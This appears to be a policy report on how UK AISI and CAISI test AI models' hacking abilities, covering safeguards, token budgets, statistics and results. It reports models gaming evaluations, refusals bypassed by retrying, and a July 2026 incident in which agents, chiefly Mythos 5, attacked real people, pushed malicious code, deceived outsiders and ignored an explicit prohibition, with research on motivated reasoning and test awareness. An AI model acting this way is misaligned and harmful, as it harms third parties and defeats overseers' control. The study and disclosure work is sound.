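CAISI distinguishes between system-level safeguards, such as cyber classifiers, and model-level safeguards, such as trained refusals. When it compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it tested the three American models with their system-level safeguards disabled but left every model's trained refusals in place, so a model could still lose points by refusing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and that a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusal.

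Testers try to measure a model's maximum ability because governments have to prepare for what could happen if the safeguards fail. A developer can add or remove a classifier in a day, and someone who stole the model's weights could run it without one. If officials tested only the model with its safeguards on, a low score might no longer reflect the model's usable abilities once someone found a way around them.

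The UK AI Security Institute says that the configurations of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol it tested in July 2026 were not commercially available. If a customer gave the public versions the same task, a filter might block the request, so the test results are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer will get.

CAISI tests the public versions separately. On ten exploit-development tasks, it counted how many messages a model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it, up to 300 turns. A low count indicates stronger safeguards, whereas a low score on the capability test means that the model lacks skill or has refused. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks.

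The term "maximum ability" slightly overstates what the capability tests measure. UK AISI uses a simple agent and said that its results for open-weight models probably understate their abilities slightly, because it had not tried to optimise the set-up for them. The tested model has fewer restrictions than the public product, but an attacker who built a better agent around the model might achieve more with it than the testers did.

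### Tools and instructions

Both institutes run many of their tests with a basic agent from Inspect, a free testing program that UK AISI published in 2024. The agent works in a loop in which the model reasons about what to do, takes an action such as running a command, and reads the result. The agent also has a standard collection of security tools on The Last Ones. CAISI keeps the agent and the token budget the same across models so it can compare their scores.

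A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attack produces far more than that. Testers therefore use compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary that the model writes. Without it, a model would reach that limit long before it used 100 million tokens. A bad summary could omit a detail that the model needs later, so some failures may result more from bad summaries than from weak hacking ability.

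Testers instruct the model to attack, and on a cyber range they also give it access to the network. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model would attack anyone unprompted, or that it could get into the network by itself. The wording of the prompt can also affect scores. CAISI found that scores on its mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. It did not publish a similar comparison for hacking tasks.

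Tools can also let a model cheat. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's records for successes that didn't show the intended skill. On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, some models looked up the answers on the internet. The NIST write-up reports three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3. On another benchmark, models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and the automatic scorer gave them credit. Cheating occurred in at least 4.8% of the records for that benchmark and at least 0.3% of those for Cybench.

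These shares are small, but cheating may become more common as models get better at finding shortcuts. In July 2026 AISI said it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Removing internet access would prevent some cheating, but it would also make the test less realistic, because a real attacker can download tools and read documentation. Hamin and Edelman recommend clear rules in the prompt and a review of the transcripts, which other AI models can help with.

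### The token budget

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. The model's reasoning usually counts towards the token budget too. An agent uses up the budget quickly because it rereads much of the earlier record each time it acts.

UK AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons on its narrow suite, so that it can compare new models with old ones. In May 2026 it also said that without the cap, the best models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The institute allows 100 million tokens on ranges, and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint was still improving when it reached that limit.

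AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (4.3 doublings) adds about 22 points. Adding five more points would require another 50 million tokens.

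A low token cap affects results most on long tasks, and a model that fails at 2.5 million tokens may simply have run out. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. In its study with Irregular, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million.

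The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. For models released over the year before the institute's analysis, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. The 14-hour estimate at the larger budget is somewhat uncertain because the institute had to extrapolate beyond the longest task in the suite, which takes a human 12 hours.

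Large token budgets are not very expensive for a government. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost UK AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 per model. A full 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Time may be a bigger constraint than money, especially if officials have only 30 days with a model.

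CAISI gave each model one million "weighted" tokens for the hacking challenges in its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation. The weighting changes how tokens are counted, so this limit isn't directly comparable to the British ones.

### The 2026 study of inference compute

Inference compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, rather than during its training. Evaluators had seldom varied it widely while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed, but McFadyen and colleagues did so with six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks covering software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge.

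Each model had five attempts at every task under each of two conditions, with a limit of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. In one condition, the software reported whether each submitted answer was right. In the other, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the software stopped it if it kept repeating itself.

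The researchers added hacking results that UK AISI had already collected: ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five models on The Last Ones. This brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. To judge whether a model was still improving at the token limit, they compared its score there with its score at half the limit:

*g* = [*y*(limit) − *y*(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here *y* is the score in percentage points, and *g* is the rate of improvement for each tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 63% at 50 million, *g* is about 10. The researchers treated the score as levelling off when *g* was below 1.

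On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the oldest) at a low score and the later Mythos Preview checkpoint at a high one. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* had found no plateau on UK AISI's two ranges, but it covered models only up to February 2026. The newest models may be reaching the limit of what The Last Ones can measure.

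Raising the token budget helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, rose by about 12 points when the budget was raised above its usual level, while scores on a medical benchmark and one of the two software benchmarks rose by less than half a point. Hacking is probably among the areas that benefit most because an agent can check whether an exploit worked and try something else if it didn't.

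Newer models solved more of the hacking tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens on those they could solve. The gains in tasks solved and consistency were largest on the harder tasks, where a small token budget is most likely to cut an attempt short. A government that kept its old token budget could therefore miss much of the improvement.

Feedback also mattered on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers raised its score by 25 points when it was told whether each was right, and by only 9 when it wasn't. The researchers couldn't make this comparison for hacking because every hacking run included feedback. That is fairly realistic, since an intruder can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

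The study used one simple agent, and its hacking results came from earlier tests outside the controlled experiment. McFadyen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound on what models can do. They recommend publishing a curve of scores across budgets, along with the rules of the test. That isn't yet normal practice. Of the 61 sources they checked for the other benchmarks, 42 gave no token budget.

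UK AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets. It is also trying to use runs with smaller budgets to predict the results of runs with larger ones, which would be useful when a review is short.

### Attempts and partial progress

An agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

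1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model completes a range 30% of the time, as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint did, testers who run it once have a 70% chance of missing this ability. With ten attempts, that chance falls to about 3%. The average success rate is better for comparing models, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that worked. If ten attempts cost $50 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $250. The figure tends to fall at first as the token budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

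Testers also have to decide how to report incomplete attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones and Kimi K3 averaged 17, but Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 had not completed it.

### Where the model runs

CAISI tests closed models through a cloud service. For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, it downloaded the weights and ran the models on cloud servers it controlled. This way, CAISI knows exactly which version it is testing and doesn't have to send private tasks to a Chinese company. It warned that the developers' own services might give different results, especially on tests of safeguards.

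UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not describe. They published their joint assessment on 23 July 2026. Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July.

They managed to run Kimi K3 on ten attempts at The Last Ones, each with the usual 100 million tokens, and on the 41 exploit-development tasks in ExploitBench. So they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability only on ExploitBench.

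UK AISI had planned to test the model after the release of its weights, which would have allowed a fuller test. But by then anyone could have downloaded the weights, so it would have been too late for officials to warn defenders in advance.

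## What the published tests found and how far to trust the numbers

In December 2026, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-secured simulated company network on every attempt they finished. In April, the best model it had tested completed a much easier network in 3 attempts out of 10. That improvement is too large to be luck, but the individual figures are less precise than they look because most come from about ten attempts at one network. None of the British networks had a security team trying to stop the attack.

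### Results since the summer of 2026

The harder network is Zero Energy, which has no planted route for a model to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in 11 of 12, and an infrastructure fault cut off the other attempt, according to Thesis9. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, though it might have done better with more time or different prompts. AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

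Both Astra models have perfect records, so only time and cost can show whether the newer one is better. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest of the 12 attempts, and that attempt cost about $50.

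Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search. Because of the configuration error in the range, the models also started roughly where an intruder with a foothold but no login credentials would. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can take over such a network from the inside, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside.

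A week later, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares Moonshot AI's newest open-weight model with a model Anthropic released in June. The tests used three new ranges with stronger security than the early ones. On a range called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version. Neither model completed the Zero Energy range.

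The July results suggest that Zero Energy is much harder than The Last Ones. The technology site The Decoder described charts showing that GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 both came close to completing The Last Ones. Neither model has solved Zero Energy.

### The spring results

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. The UK AI Security Institute reported that it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

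Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. Those three account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. Mythos Preview's lead came largely from the attempts in which it got past the point where attempts usually stalled and then finished.

AISI later reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 3. It had first reported 2 for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

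Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks 73% of the time. In its report on GPT-5.5, the institute gave success rates of 71.4% for that model, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder noted that the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview was within the margin of error.

Mythos Preview's drop from 73% to 68.6% could also be noise, or the set of tasks may have changed. Either way, a difference of four or five points on these tests isn't worth much attention, though the gap of almost 20 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 probably is.

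### What ten attempts can show

If a model completes a range in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could be well above or below 30%. A standard way to work out the plausible values is the Wilson interval. For an observed success rate *p* in *n* attempts, the 95% interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 3 successes in 10, the formula gives 0.36 ± 0.25, or roughly 11% to 60%. The last column below shows its results for the other published counts.

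| Model | Range | Completed | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Mythos 5 | Doing Life | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
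| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a lot. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. The institute's data from this range alone can't show that the later version was better. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead over Mythos 5 is even weaker evidence of a real difference, since it amounts to one attempt.

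By contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra's interval is entirely above the first Mythos Preview's, even though Astra was attacking a harder network.

About 100 attempts would reduce the margin of error to ten percentage points either way. A full attempt at The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85. At that price, 100 attempts would cost $8,500 per model, which is very little for a government. But the extra precision would apply only to that network. If an agency had ten networks and money for 100 attempts, it would probably learn more by making ten attempts at each.

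The formula also works only if every success is genuine. In the institute's separate study of cheating, five models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder, so somebody has to read the records before trusting a count.

### Time horizons and doubling times

Time horizons let researchers compare models released years apart. AISI mainly calculates them at an 80% success rate. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's narrow suite and the model works within a low token limit.

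The best models' horizons have grown roughly exponentially with release date. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. In November 2025 the institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared.

The revision makes a large difference:

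| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Time from 16 minutes to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 39 months |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times | 23 months |

A government that planned around the first estimate would expect models to handle a full working day's task 16 months later than one that used the second. Both dates are extrapolations, and the institute warns that its curve is neither a forecast nor a fixed law.

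The newer estimate is reasonably robust. If any single model is left out, the doubling time stays between 4.1 months (7.6-fold yearly growth) and 5.0 months (5.3-fold). Results from METR, a research non-profit that does similar work on software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. METR's use of different tasks makes this useful support, but many of the models are the same, and any bias from measuring difficulty by human time would affect both estimates.

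Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. The institute said it was unclear whether their results were part of a faster trend or a one-off jump. It could not measure their horizons well, because finding the point where success falls to 80% requires tasks that the model sometimes fails. Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth every time once the institute removed the token limit.

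At that point the suite can give a lower limit for a model's horizon but hardly any upper limit, so the measurement is weakest for the models governments most want to understand.

### Benchmarks the models have outgrown

Models are becoming too capable for other hacking tests as well. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) warned in July that without new tests, policymakers would have no clear way to predict what models can do or whether developers can deploy them safely.

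ExploitBench, the public set of browser flaws, was still useful that month. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the most capable models developed exploits that let them run any code on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. OpenAI later reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

But the same model scored only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Two possible explanations are that the newer flaws are harder to exploit and that GPT-6 Astra saw discussions of the older ones during training. Either way, the 39% is a better guide to how a model would do against a flaw found last week, which is what worries people who have to install security updates.

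noze reads the 100% as a sign that the test is exhausted, and that seems right. A perfect score still shows that the model can do those 41 tasks, but it can't show how much further its ability goes.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, covering hacking among other subjects. The main hacking scores are below. The Kimi K3 results come from joint work with UK AISI.

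| Model and date of published results | Test | Chinese model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | CVE-Bench | 50.5% | GPT-5 65.6%, Opus 4 66.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Cybench | 40.0% | GPT-5 73.5%, Opus 4 46.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | GPT-5.5 71%, Opus 4.6 46% |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ExploitBench | 32% | GLM-5.2 24% |
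| Kimi K3, July 2026 | The Last Ones, average step reached | 17 | Best US models 28.5 |

The two scores of 32% have nothing to do with each other, because the tests are different. DeepSeek's is also partly an estimate.

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, an earlier Chinese model. Kimi led by about 14 points on CVE-Bench, but the two models had the same score on Cybench, where both scored below gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

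In July the gap was still wide on the hardest work. Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on any ExploitBench task. But UK AISI and CAISI also found that it completed all of The Last Ones once, a range that only Mythos Preview had completed as of April. They noted that four publicly released closed models had also completed it, and the best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

CAISI's best-known figure is its estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. To get it, CAISI gave each of 35 models a single ability score based on 16 benchmarks. It then plotted the scores against release dates and fitted one trend line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. The lag is the time between the two lines reaching the same score.

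DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which CAISI considered similar to GPT-5, a model about eight months older. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, a 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

The eight-month figure mostly measures abilities other than hacking, though people often quote it in discussions of hacking. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's hacking score, a fifth of the total, came from one benchmark and was partly estimated.

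The choice of benchmarks matters far more than the margin of error on DeepSeek's score, which was 28 points. American models had gained about 460 points in eight months, so 28 points is only about half a month of progress.

Critics could object that CAISI chose tests that made a Chinese model look bad. CAISI belongs to a department that wants American AI to dominate, so it has some reason to welcome this result.

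CAISI committed to its test suite in advance, which answers the charge of cherry-picking but doesn't settle whether the suite was fair. The detailed scores show how much the result depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, so someone interested only in mathematics could reasonably say that it had caught up. It was also within a point of Opus 4.6 on a well-known science test. But it fell behind on hacking, on abstract reasoning and on a private programming test, where it scored 44% against 60% for Opus 4.6.

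The tests on which DeepSeek did badly, though, are more relevant to a government worried about cyber-attacks. An agent that breaks into a network has to work through a long and unfamiliar problem, and a good score on a mathematics exam is poor evidence that it can.

### The open-weight lag in hacking

In July 2026, UK AISI reported that the leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

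The method is simpler than CAISI's. The institute looked for a closed model with results similar to GLM-5.2's and counted the months between the two release dates. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the leading models even when it was new. This suggests that the "four to seven months" figure somewhat understates DeepSeek's lag on whole attacks.

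Matching models this way is imprecise because it depends on which closed models exist. If no developer had released anything in February, GLM-5.2's closest match might have been a month or two older or newer. The institute also trusts the range comparison less than the narrow-task comparison because it has few ranges. Only 8 of the 70 narrow tasks are at expert level, so the narrow-task comparison mostly measures performance on easier work.

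The July study could not show whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. The December test of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that they have. The model came out in October, and Moonshot AI published its weights in November, so it matched Mythos 5 after four or five months. The institute concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same.

A model a few months behind the leader is still significantly less capable. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four months behind can handle tasks a bit over half as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. But defenders have only those few months to prepare before anyone can download a similar model without working safeguards.

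Open models may also be cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the narrow tasks that DeepSeek and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost 28 cents per task and Opus cost $12.50. An attacker may accept a lower success rate if each attempt is that cheap, but repeated attempts don't help with a step the model can't do at all.

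### From a high score to real danger

These scores may not translate into successful attacks, mainly because the early ranges were easy targets, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real intruder has to obtain first, for example by stealing a password.

A rough calculation shows how much defenders could lower a model's success rate. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried a 5% chance that somebody would notice the intruder and shut it out, only about 19% of attacks would escape detection. A model that completed the undefended range 60% of the time would then succeed about 12% of the time. With a 1% chance of detection at each step, it would succeed about 43% of the time.

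The calculation is crude, because a model that had evidence it was being watched might work more quietly, and real defenders often notice an alarm too late. An attacker can also try many companies, and with a 12% success rate could expect to break into two or three of 20 similar networks.

Many real networks also have nobody watching them. A small clinic or local charity may have a network more like The Last Ones than like a bank's, so the test's lack of defenders matters less there. The evidence supports the institute's conclusion about such networks, but it would be a mistake to apply the same score to a large bank.

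Later tests added some defences. The new ranges on which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 have basic protections such as real-time antivirus, and Zero Energy has automated security controls. The Astra models got past Zero Energy's controls every time, so the weakness of the early ranges no longer explains the best results. But nobody investigates or responds to alarms on any of these ranges, and the institute says its results cannot show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access on a live network. Since April, the institute has been planning ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

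Private testers have also used defended targets. In September 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models, partly on how far they could get through a defended network. It deliberately gave them no supporting software. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos reached the end, but that adding cheap software erased the ranking. A ranking of models tested without such software is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker with ordinary programming skills could do.

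Irregular's separate evasion test comes closest to measuring whether a model could avoid being caught. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although scores for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100% with Astra. If that result holds more widely, models are getting better at breaking in but not at hiding. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

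Epoch AI reports that sceptics also point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks but did not lead to a catastrophe when it launched. This is fair evidence that a model with such scores won't necessarily cause a disaster as soon as customers can use it. It is weaker evidence about the model's full ability, because the testers had switched off safeguards that were active in the public version.

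In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks involved no new weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC attributed this largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

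After the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The autumn attacks suggest that governments should also track how much a successful attack costs with a model anyone can download. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful runs on the new ranges cost about $42 each, and it refused none of the tasks.

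## When a test reaches real people and systems

In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took action against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute disclosed this on 4 August and said it had found no resulting harm. Its staff had told the agents to break into a simulated network and had given them open internet access, with no explicit limits on what they could do online. The incident was largely a failure of test design, though that doesn't fully explain what the models did.

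### The incident

The UK AI Security Institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten of the runs, agents took actions that went beyond the exercise, 19 in total by the institute's count. The worst case involved trying to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive real people into helping. The table is based on the institute's totals.

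| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About 21% of Mythos 5's runs went wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The runs were not independent, which makes these rates less informative. One agent's sustained effort produced most of the 19 actions, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online, so the nine bad runs can't be counted as nine separate decisions by the model.

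The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff started reading the agent's records within minutes and declared an incident. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Later that day they disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

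Before going public, the institute told GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of this took place. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, and the two organisations worked together to remove what the agents had left and notify affected users.

An hour is a quick response, but the agents had been active for about three days by then. People outside the institute prevented the worst outcomes. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only inside an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from the institute's technical report that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced. The institute concedes that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. The lack of harm is therefore weak evidence that its precautions were adequate.

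The institute also says that no agent escaped from its sandbox, the environment that isolates a test from other systems. The agents used a connection that staff had deliberately provided, and none tried to attack the institute's own network. A stronger sandbox of the same kind would not have blocked the traffic, because the design allowed it.

### The institute's account of the causes

The institute's basic explanation is that the agents were trying to finish the task. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. Several features of the test made this behavior more likely.

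Staff had left internet access open so that agents could download tools and, as usual, had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so its loosest controls were on agents it had told to hack. That is hard to defend, even if realism seemed most valuable in those tests.

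The task was also very hard, and a configuration error made it harder. In some runs, the prompt misled the agent into concluding that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. The institute thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to overstep their limits. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so correcting the prompt would not have fully solved the problem.

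The prompts apparently didn't forbid agents from using the open internet against outsiders or from manipulating people. The institute says it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. But OpenAI said both actions by its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used the internet in ways the prompt prohibited, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. Both accounts could be true if the prompts prohibited only some uses of the internet, or if they differed between runs. The difference matters because breaking a stated rule is a worse sign than breaking an unstated one.

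Finally, the evaluation had no dedicated real-time monitoring. The general monitoring system detected the unusual traffic after the fact. A dedicated system could have flagged or blocked the agents sooner.

Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters. This is a fair criticism of the institute, but it overstates how much the set-up explains. Five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, and Mythos 5 took none in 34 of its 43, so the conditions allowed the behaviour but didn't make it inevitable. The other models' clean records don't prove that they were safer, though, because they may have been less able to attempt anything so elaborate.

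### Whether the model treated its targets as real

In August the institute could not say whether the agents had recognised that they were dealing with real people. Mythos 5 had described its targets as "personas", as if the testers had invented them. If the model had good reason to believe they were invented, the incident would mostly show that the test was confusing.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation for the institute. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the worst behaviour and added facts indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Then they let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. They also asked it directly whether going ahead would harm anyone and whether it was within the scope of the test.

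After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every observed sample, even with 16 added facts. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

An explicit prohibition therefore had a much larger effect than evidence that the target was real. This supports the institute's view that the missing limits contributed to the incident. It also shows that instructions alone aren't a sufficient barrier, since the model violated this one in 3 of 25 samples (12%). With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 30%. That rate might also be lower if the prohibition appeared in the prompt, where operators would normally put it.

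The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the model's reasoning. All of them supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, and the researchers found none for the opposite conclusion. Ordinary confusion ought to produce some mistakes in both directions, so they interpreted this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue.

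Other models showed similar problems. Six of the seven models that the researchers tested this way often attacked in situations where they had answered that an attack would cause harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

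The experiment still can't establish what Mythos 5 "believed" in July, because a model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of what drives its actions. Anthropic found this when it investigated separate incidents in its own tests. On 30 July, the company said its models had apparently attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation and admitted it had relied too heavily on what the models said.

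Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reported that Anthropic also studied the British incident and called the model's behaviour severe. Anthropic agreed with the institute that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but the two differed over why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training, or from newer models being more likely to notice when they are being evaluated. If the second explains most of it, good behaviour in a test is poor evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

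### Changes at the institute and the METR review

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. The institute could then resume most of its testing, though it described this as only the first phase.

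The pause lasted roughly two months. A similar one in the American programme would outlast the government's 30 days with a covered model.

The institute also promised to check that tasks are solvable by the intended route and to audit past evaluations for behaviour it had missed. Such audits are difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents. It later discovered that the search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

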